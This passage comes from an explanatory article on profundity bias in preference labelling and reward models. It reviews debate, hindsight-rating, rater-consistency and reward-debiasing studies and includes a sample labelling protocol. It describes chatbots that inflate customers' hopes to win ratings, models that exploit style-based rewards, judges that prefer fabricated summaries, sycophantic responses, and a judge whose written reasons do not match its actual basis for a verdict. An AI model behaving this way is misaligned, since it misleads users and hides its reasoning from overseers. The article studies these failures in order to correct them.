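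Julian Michael and colleagues tested debate in 2023 with difficult questions about long passages. Two debaters who had read the passage argued for different answers. A judge, who saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal, decided between them. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

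A fluent argument for the wrong answer is hard to resist when a judge's only source of information is a single adviser. An opponent can reduce this danger by quoting a line that contradicts the argument. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, language models debated and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who heard no arguments. Making the debaters more persuasive improved judges' accuracy, apparently because it helped the side defending the truth more than its opponent.

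These results depend on having a correct answer and a text to quote. A sentence about the body's forgotten wholeness has neither. A debater could still ask what would be different if the sentence were false, but the other side might reply with something equally grand, and a judge who likes that style could be persuaded by both the sentence and the reply. A project that uses critiques or debates should therefore include some deliberately misleading ones and count how often raters follow them.

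Both kinds of help mainly address misjudgement. Raters who already know that a response is empty learn nothing new from a critique of its emptiness, although seeing the criticism in writing may make them less willing to choose that response.

### Ratings that follow the outcome

Raters usually give their opinion of a response immediately after reading it. Liang and colleagues argue that this rewards a chatbot for raising people's hopes, because raters must predict how useful the advice will be and the chatbot has just influenced that prediction. Their alternative is to show raters what happened next before asking for a verdict. They call this hindsight simulation because a language model usually has to simulate the outcome.

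In their shopping task, the simulated customer learns whether the product has the feature she wanted before she chooses between two conversations. The difference between the two kinds of feedback is

immediate value = E[U | what the customer believes after the conversation]

hindsight value = E[U | a forecast that doesn't depend on what the chatbot said]

U is the benefit the customer eventually gets, and E is its expected value. In both cases the chatbot can affect what the customer buys. In the second case, it can't improve its score by making a bad product sound good, because the forecast comes from the product's real features. The forecast may still contain mistakes for reasons other than flattering talk.

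The 200 people who tested the shopping chatbots gave a second rating after learning whether what they bought met their requirements. People who bought nothing received no new information before this rating.

| | Trained on immediate choices | Trained on choices after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
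| Average benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

For the chatbot trained on immediate choices, the first ratings were not clearly related to the benefit customers received. The training also seemed to carry over to other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up information, the average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight training and fell to 0.43 with immediate feedback.

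This is the largest improvement from any of these methods in a study with real people, but the conditions were favourable. The study used only ten shopping scenarios, each with a clear requirement that a product either met or didn't. Language models supplied all the training labels, so although the experiment shows that people benefit from the resulting chatbot, it didn't test whether human raters would give better labels in hindsight.

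Collecting ratings in hindsight should reduce profundity bias when the user has to act on the answer. Someone who asks how to contest a parking fine and gets general reflections on justice will discover the problem when she tries to write the letter. Hindsight would also affect some raters who knew the answer was empty but liked it, since they may like it less once they need to use it. But a question about the meaning of life has no similar outcome. If a language model simulates the outcome of following vague advice, it might invent a good result and then reward the chatbot for it.

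Measuring real outcomes would avoid that problem but take longer. A project could contact people a week later and ask what they had done because of the answer. Some people won't reply, and others will have had good or bad luck unrelated to the advice, so the project would need many more participants than it would for immediate ratings.

### Why a consistent rater can still be biased

Developers often check whether each rater's labels are consistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that people with no real opinion will still give a rating, and that such ratings change when the question is repeated. They propose repeating items later, changing the wording, reversing the order of the responses and comparing answers to related questions.

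In a dataset where people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, raters' scores for prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the request.

Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the prompts and shifted average ratings by about 13 points. The more consistent raters tended to see more harm. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency isn't random noise that averages out, but they haven't tested whether removing these raters produces a better reward model.

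The more consistent raters were not necessarily better judges. Someone who rates almost every prompt close to 100 will rarely contradict herself, which could explain part of the link between consistency and severity. A rater who gives top marks to anything that sounds profound would also look very reliable.

The check measures how strong a rater's preference is, but not whether it is a good one, so a rater who always prefers profound nonsense will pass. A rater who chooses the deep version of a pair with probability p makes the same choice on two occasions with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 50% if she chooses at random, 82% if she chooses the deep version nine times in ten, and 100% if she always chooses it.

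Filtering out inconsistent raters can make the bias worse. Suppose 100 raters judge pairs of answers that differ only in tone. Twenty always choose the deep-sounding version, and the other 80 have no preference and choose at random. The deep-sounding version wins 60% of the time. The project then shows each rater five of the pairs again and keeps those who make the same choice on at least four. All 20 raters who prefer the deep-sounding version pass, along with about 15 of the others, and that version now wins about 79% of the remaining choices. The 65 rejected raters made no mistake, since the two versions had the same content.

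Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks miss differences in how raters understand "helpful". One rater may take it to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and each can apply her own meaning with perfect consistency. A rater who takes it to mean "makes me feel I have glimpsed something important" can be just as consistent. To find such differences, the researchers recommend interviewing raters about how they understand the instructions, or testing whether groups of raters use an item differently.

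A project could test for profundity bias by showing a rater the same claims in a plain tone and a deep-sounding one, far apart in the session, and asking each time whether they are true. If she believes the deep-sounding version more often, she is inconsistent, and the halo effect is the likely reason. The test works for judgements of accuracy because tone can't change whether a claim is true, but it doesn't work for preferences, since liking one version more isn't inconsistent.

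### A protocol for a small project

Suppose a charity is building a chatbot to answer health questions and wants preference labels for 300 pairs of responses. It hires 50 people to choose between responses and a separate group to check facts, because doing one task can influence the other. Before either group starts, someone who hasn't seen the responses separates the questions that call for facts or practical steps from those that call for comfort or reflection. Questions that call for both go with the factual ones.

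Each checker sees one response at a time, with links to reliable medical sources, and answers four questions in this order:

1. "In one plain sentence, what is the main thing this response tells the person to believe or do? If you can't tell, say so."
2. "What could someone observe that would show this to be wrong?"
3. "Now look it up. Is it true, false, something you couldn't verify, or something nobody could verify?"
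4. "Which other sentences could you delete without losing any information the person needs?"

The third question distinguishes claims the checker doesn't know enough to judge from claims that are empty. HelpSteer2's form had only one box for both cases, for raters who were unsure or couldn't verify key information.

The choosers see two responses in random order and answer, "If you had asked this question, which response would you rather receive?" Half of the choosers first restate the main claim of each response in a sentence, so the charity can test whether restating changes their choices. A few other people rate how profound each response sounds, because choosers who did this themselves would know after the first pair what the charity was looking for.

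Each chooser judges 40 pairs, of which 24 are real and 16 are controls. Across all choosers, this gives four choices for each of the charity's 300 pairs. The controls are scattered through the session and not marked as controls.

| Control pair | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| The same claims in a plain and a deep tone | 6 | Taste for a deep tone, with no wrong choice |
| A useful plain answer and an empty deep-sounding one | 4 | Whether the chooser notices emptiness |
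| A false plain answer and a true deep-sounding one | 4 | Whether the chooser notices an error |
| An earlier pair with the order reversed | 2 | How consistent the group is |

For example, the useful answer to a question about nosebleeds could be "Sit up, lean forward and pinch the soft part of your nose for ten minutes," and the empty answer "Let the red river find its stillness, and meet it with the calm that was always yours." For a question about colds, the false answer could be "Antibiotics clear up a cold in a few days," and the true one "A cold passes like weather over a field, and no antibiotic can hurry it."

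The eight pairs with a right choice serve as the screen, and a chooser passes with six or more correct. Somebody who always picks the deep-sounding answer gets four right and fails, as does somebody who guesses the study's purpose and always picks the plain one. A person choosing at random passes about 14% of the time, and one who is right nine times in ten passes about 96% of the time. The charity discards the factual labels of choosers who fail but keeps their labels for questions about comfort, where their taste is as good as anyone's. It doesn't exclude anybody for their choices on the six pairs that differ only in tone.

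Those six pairs yield 300 choices from the whole group, and the charity should spread them over at least 50 different questions. If each person's choices are correlated at 0.1, the 300 choices carry about as much information as 200 independent ones, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 60% preference for the deep tone. The trial would probably miss a 55% preference. The comparison between choosers who restate the claims and those who don't could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more.

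The choosers need about 100 hours if they spend two minutes on each pair, or four minutes if they also restate the claims. Two checkers, each spending six minutes per response on 600 responses, need another 120 hours in total. At the $16.50 an hour that Wu and colleagues paid, the choosing and checking would cost about $3,600. If the charity hired specialists at $125 an hour as checkers, the checking would cost $15,000.

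## Correcting the labels and the reward model afterwards

A developer who has thousands of preference labels may not be able to afford to collect them again. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to remove unwanted preferences later, by adding training pairs, reweighting existing pairs, or adjusting the reward model's scores. Most of this work concerns length and formatting, which a program can measure. Some concerns vagueness, but no published study has tested these methods on a profound tone.

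### Retraining on rewritten pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected their four reward models with the same kind of rewriting they had used to measure the biases. For vagueness, the procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4o labels the responses in the Skywork pairs as vague or not, and the team keeps pairs in which neither response is vague.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the rejected response so that it sounds comprehensive but gives little detail.
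3. The chosen response stays as it was, and the vague rewrite takes the place of the rejected one.
4. The team fine-tunes the reward model on 1,000 of these new pairs.

Suppose raters preferred an answer about visceral fat to an equally specific one about bone density. In the new pair, the answer about visceral fat is still the preferred one, but the other answer is a vague paragraph on how exercise "supports many aspects of wellbeing". Training on this pair lowers the reward model's score for the vague paragraph.

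Nobody judges the new pairs. The team assumes that a specific response that lost will still lose when rewritten to be vague. This is usually reasonable, but a response that lost because of one error may improve if the rewrite leaves the error out.

The table shows how the reward models changed, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in skew rate | Change in miscalibration rate |
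|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The method worked best for vagueness. Retraining reduced how often the models chose the vague version from about 61% of pairs to about 31%. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The team also trained models on vagueness, jargon and length together, using 500 pairs for each. These models chose the vague version 38.5% of the time, and their RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9% on average.

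The models' disagreement with people rose slightly for lists and sycophancy, although both intervals include zero. Before retraining, the models' preference for lists was about as strong as people's and their preference for sycophancy was slightly weaker, so weakening either preference couldn't reduce the disagreement.

After retraining, the models chose the jargon version 21.7% of the time, close to the human majority's 20.9%. But they still disagreed with the majority on at least a third of the pairs, about what we would expect if the two sets of choices were unrelated. The models had learned to reject jargon about as often as people do, but apparently hadn't learned to recognize the cases where people mind it.

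The vagueness result may also overstate what the models learned. GPT-4o wrote the vague responses for both the training pairs and the test pairs, following the same instruction. A reward model could do well on the test by learning to score GPT-4o's particular style of vagueness lower, and might still overrate other kinds of vague writing.

The team tested only the reward models and didn't train a language model on their scores, so we don't know whether a chatbot would become less vague. The remaining 31% could matter, because selecting responses by reward can amplify a bias on the prompts where the reward still favours it.

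### Subtracting the value of a style

A cheaper method leaves the reward model as it is and corrects its scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that each score is the sum of two parts:

r(x) = r*(x) + b(c(x))

Here x is a prompt with a response, r is the reward model's score, and r* is the score it would give without the bias. The term c is a measurable feature such as length, and b is the bonus for that feature. To estimate b, the researchers fit a curve that predicts the reward from length alone, using a regression that gives the most weight to responses of similar length. They then subtract the curve's prediction from each score. Chatbot Arena applies a similar idea to votes in its style-adjusted rankings.

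The correction needs no new labels, and Huang and colleagues could adjust 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.29 to 0.02. Combining the regression with a fixed penalty per character raised average RewardBench scores by 3.11 points, while correcting for the number of lists raised them by 1.86 points.

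They also used corrected scores to label pairs of responses, then trained language models on those pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares responses and a regression adjusts for length, the win rate was higher than with uncorrected scores by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 8B and about 7 points for Gemma 2 9B.

The method assumes that responses with more of the feature are, on average, neither better nor worse than the rest. Suppose a reward model measures quality perfectly, except that it adds one point to any deep-sounding response. The correction subtracts the average score gap between deep and plain responses from the scores of the deep ones. If deep responses are better or worse on average, that gap includes the real difference in quality, so the correction removes more or less than the one-point bias.

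| Responses | True quality | Reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Depth unrelated to quality** | | | |
| Two plain | 2 and 4 | 2 and 4 | 2 and 4 |
| Two deep | 2 and 4 | 3 and 5 | 2 and 4 |
| **Deep responses better** | | | |
| Two plain | 2 and 4 | 2 and 4 | 2 and 4 |
| Two deep | 5 and 7 | 6 and 8 | 2 and 4 |

When depth is unrelated to quality, the average rewards are 3 for plain responses and 4 for deep ones, and subtracting the one-point gap restores the true scores. When the deep responses are better, the averages are 3 and 7, and the correction subtracts four points, of which one was bias and three were real quality. The better plain response now scores 4 and the weaker deep one scores 2, although the deep one's true score is a point higher. The corrected scores are identical in the two cases, so a developer couldn't detect the mistake from them.

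The opposite case matters more for profundity bias, because deep-sounding responses are suspected of often saying less. Suppose the two deep responses have a true quality of 0 and 2. With the bonus they score 1 and 3, an average of 2, which is still one point below the plain responses. The regression attributes this gap to a bias against depth and adds a point to each deep response, doubling the undeserved bonus.

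A developer could avoid both mistakes by estimating the bonus from matched pairs that make the same claims in different tones. In the example, the deep-sounding version would score one point higher in every pair, and the developer would subtract that point. The method requires good rewrites, but people don't have to choose between them.

### Giving the bias its own score

A developer can also train the reward model to keep the unwanted preference separate from the start. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, trained a reward model that gives each response two scores, r_Q for quality and r_L for length. During training, the sum of the two has to predict which response raters chose:

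P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_Q(A) + r_L(A) − r_Q(B) − r_L(B))

An additional term in the loss controls which score learns what:

|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)

Here ρ is the correlation across a batch of responses. Training minimizes this term, so r_L comes to follow length closely and r_Q becomes uncorrelated with it. The researchers then discard r_L and train the language model on r_Q alone. Length can still help the reward model fit the raters' choices, but it adds nothing to the language model's reward.

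Raters had chosen the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with them.

| Response that raters chose | Ordinary reward model | *ODIN* |
|---|---|---|
| The longer one | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| The shorter one | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The corrected model's overall accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for the ordinary model, so the ordinary model's strong preference for length had added little accuracy. But when raters chose the shorter response, even the corrected model was wrong more than half the time, so removing the correlation with length evidently didn't remove every advantage of long responses.

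Unlike Bharadwaj and colleagues, the *ODIN* team trained language models with the corrected reward. Eight students compared these models' responses with responses of similar average length from models trained on an ordinary reward and a length penalty. The students preferred the *ODIN* models in every comparison. They had instructions to value brevity, which may have affected their choices less than usual because the lengths were similar.

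To use this method for profundity, a developer would need to rate how profound each training response sounds, which is harder than measuring length because a program can count length without error. If the ratings are poor, some of the bonus for a profound tone will stay in the quality score. Like regression, the method will also distort the quality score if profound-sounding responses really are better or worse on average, because it forces the score to have no correlation with tone.

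### Finding the bias inside the model or its training data

Several newer methods target the bias inside the reward model. Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, use a sparse autoencoder to find the internal features that respond to Markdown formatting, and suppress them when the model scores a response. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, instead suppress individual neurons whose activity correlates strongly with known biases. This changes less than 2% of the neurons and reduces several biases at once. Language models trained on labels from small reward models corrected in this way performed about as well as those trained on labels from a leading model with 70 billion parameters.

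Most of the neurons were in the model's early layers. That may suit features such as length, but a model probably has to interpret a sentence before it can detect that the sentence is empty. Suppressing neurons linked to abstract vocabulary might penalise real philosophical arguments as well as imitations of them.

These methods start from a feature somebody has defined. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) try to correct bias without measuring it directly. They assume that a text arises from hidden factors, only some of which are relevant to what people intend to reward, and prove that the relevant ones can be recovered from data under their assumptions. This is attractive for profundity, which is hard to measure, but the proof can't show whether a reader's pleasure in a deep tone is one of the relevant factors.

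In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) corrected a reward model's training data. They estimated how each of 74,508 Skywork preference pairs affected the model's performance on RM-Bench, a test that presents correct and incorrect answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. They then gave more weight to pairs they expected to reduce the effect of style and less to pairs they expected to increase it. About 5% of the pairs received a negative weight, and for these they swapped the chosen and rejected responses before training the model again.

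| RM-Bench pairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect answer has the more elaborate style | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Both answers have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Correct answer has the more elaborate style | 87.6% | 73.6% |

The reward model became less dependent on style, but no better at recognising correct answers. It gained 14.2 points where style had misled it and lost 14.0 where style had helped. This could still be an improvement, because a language model in training can learn to exploit a reward for style but not an even mixture of mistakes. The result may somewhat overstate how well the method works, since the researchers used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to test the reward model.

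One severe side effect appeared on RM-Bench requests that touch on safety but that a chatbot should answer. When the correct response to such a request also had the more elaborate style, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to a small class of training pairs in which a fuller answer was preferred to a short refusal. These pairs teach a model to answer harmless questions, but they look like examples of the length bias that the method is meant to remove.

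### Judges that write out their reasons

An ordinary reward model produces only a number, which doesn't show why it prefers a response. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, trained an LLM judge called Con-J to write a reason before giving its verdict. They had a seven-billion-parameter language model judge each pair eight times, then separated the judgements that matched the human label from those that didn't. If all eight favoured the same response, they had the model write one judgement in favour of each response. They then used direct preference optimization to make the matching judgements more likely.

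To test whether reasons protect against bias, the researchers planted a bias in a set of mathematics problems. In every pair, the chosen answer was correct and the rejected one was wrong. In some of the training pairs, they rewrote the correct answer in a conversational style and the wrong one in a formal style. In another version, they padded the correct answer with a paraphrase of itself. A judge could learn to choose by style instead of checking the mathematics. The test pairs reversed the pattern, so a judge that relied on style would get them wrong.

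Con-J did better than an ordinary reward model trained on the same biased pairs. It also did significantly better than a version of itself that gave no reasons when the planted style affected more than 20% of the training pairs (33% for padding). Giving reasons made no clear difference on ordinary test pairs.

These results are encouraging, but the labels always favored the correct answer, and the style only accompanied it. Profundity bias could produce labels that favor the worse answer because of its tone. Con-J's training would then reward whatever reasons supported that choice, and the judge might learn to give fluent justifications for preferring grand prose.

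One of Con-J's published judgements suggests how this might look. Con-J compared two titles for a paper on rural development and chose "Comprehensive Rural Revitalization: Deep Integration of Strategies and Practices", saying it had "broader applicability and depth of description". The human label matched this choice, and GPT-4o gave the reason full marks for correctness.

The written reason may also not be the real one. As training made Con-J's verdicts more accurate, its reasons matched them less well. In one arithmetic problem it chose the correct answer, but its reason covered only how the two answers were presented and left out the calculation error in the wrong one. A developer who reads the reasons to look for profundity bias could therefore miss it.

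### When a correction goes too far

Bharadwaj and colleagues' new pairs label every vague response as the worse one. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn that general statements are always bad, which would be wrong in at least three common situations.

Sometimes nobody knows the specific answer. If someone asks how long a relative with a serious illness will live, "It varies a great deal, and her doctors can give you a better idea than I can" is vague but honest, whereas "About fourteen months" would be made up. Other questions need a general answer because the user has left something out, such as the country in a question about tenants' rights, or has asked for an overview. Figurative language can also carry information. Comparing voltage to water pressure helps a beginner understand a circuit, but a crude detector might treat it like an empty phrase such as the body's "forgotten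 wholeness".

There is evidence that LLM judges already make the opposite error. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) collected cases in which judges preferred a flawed response because of its style. They named six patterns, including concreteness bias, a tendency to trust responses that contain numbers, citations or complex terms. On the 14 test cases for this pattern, each shown in both orders, GPT-4o chose the better response 92.9% of the time, GPT-3.5 60.7%, and one specialised judge only 14.3%. Training a judge to dislike vagueness could make concreteness bias more common, because an invented statistic can impress a judge as much as a vague claim that sounds profound.

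The judges did worse when the honest response was to admit a problem. For example, when a user asked for a summary but forgot to include the text, the good response asked for it and the bad one summarised an imaginary text. GPT-4o chose the good response only half the time, and Mixtral, an open model, chose it 3.8% of the time. Training on ordinary preference data seemed to make performance worse, as a small Llama model fell from 61.5% to 34.6%. These percentages are rough because there were only 13 such cases.

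To correct such errors, Park and colleagues built pairs of responses in which the rejected one was attractive but wrong or off topic. Adding these pairs to the training data raised the Llama judge's accuracy from 34.6% to 92.3% on the missing-text cases and from 66.3% to 85.0% across all six patterns. A reward model also improved overall, from 71.3% to 77.5%, but its accuracy fell from 53.8% to 46.2% on the missing-text cases and from 91.7% to 58.3% on cases where a familiar fact competes with the answer the user asked for.

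Park and colleagues acknowledge that a collection of counter-examples introduces a bias in the opposite direction, and they recommend using theirs, *OffsetBias*, only alongside other data. The Skywork collection combines the *OffsetBias* pairs with other data, so the reward models that preferred vague responses 61% of the time had already trained on those pairs. Training a model to reject polished errors therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make it reject empty generalities.

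A developer who wants to penalise vagueness could add pairs in which the more general response should win, such as an honest "nobody knows" against a confident fabrication, or a useful metaphor against a dull, incomplete explanation. It would also make sense to hold back some pairs of each kind for testing, because an overall benchmark score can hide failures on particular kinds of request. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the RM-Bench average fell by only 0.4 points while accuracy on some safety requests collapsed.

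### Whose choices set the target

A lower skew rate isn't always an improvement. Bharadwaj and colleagues' retraining lowered it for all five features, which would have looked like five successes without human choices for comparison. But people also favored lists, so the models' skew toward them needed less correction. Developers need human choices or a similar reference to decide how far a correction should go.

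Adjusting a reward model to match human preferences reproduces any bias in those preferences. Suppose people choose the deep-sounding version of the same claims 58% of the time, while a reward model scores it higher 50% of the time. A developer who treats 58% as the correct rate would train the reward model to score the deep-sounding version higher more often.

The miscalibration rate can mislead in the same way. In a set of 100 pairs, each with a plain true answer and a deep-sounding false one, the human majority might pick the false answer in 30. A reward model that always picks the true answer would then have a miscalibration rate of 30%, while one that copies every human mistake would have a rate of 0%.

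The sycophancy result is an example of this problem. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, and the retrained models chose it less often. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection, but someone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't flatter its users could reasonably call it progress. Further measurement of people's preferences would not settle the disagreement.

The reference for vagueness came from three of the study's authors. Their choices on technical questions are a poor guide to how vague a reply to a grieving user should be. For factual questions, a developer could use specialists' verdicts on accuracy and completeness as the reference, and keep people's preferences for requests where the reply should suit their taste.

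Even a sound reference can be too small. The 20.9% figure for jargon comes from 91 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 29%. A developer who tunes a reward model to match 20.9% exactly is partly fitting it to sampling noise.
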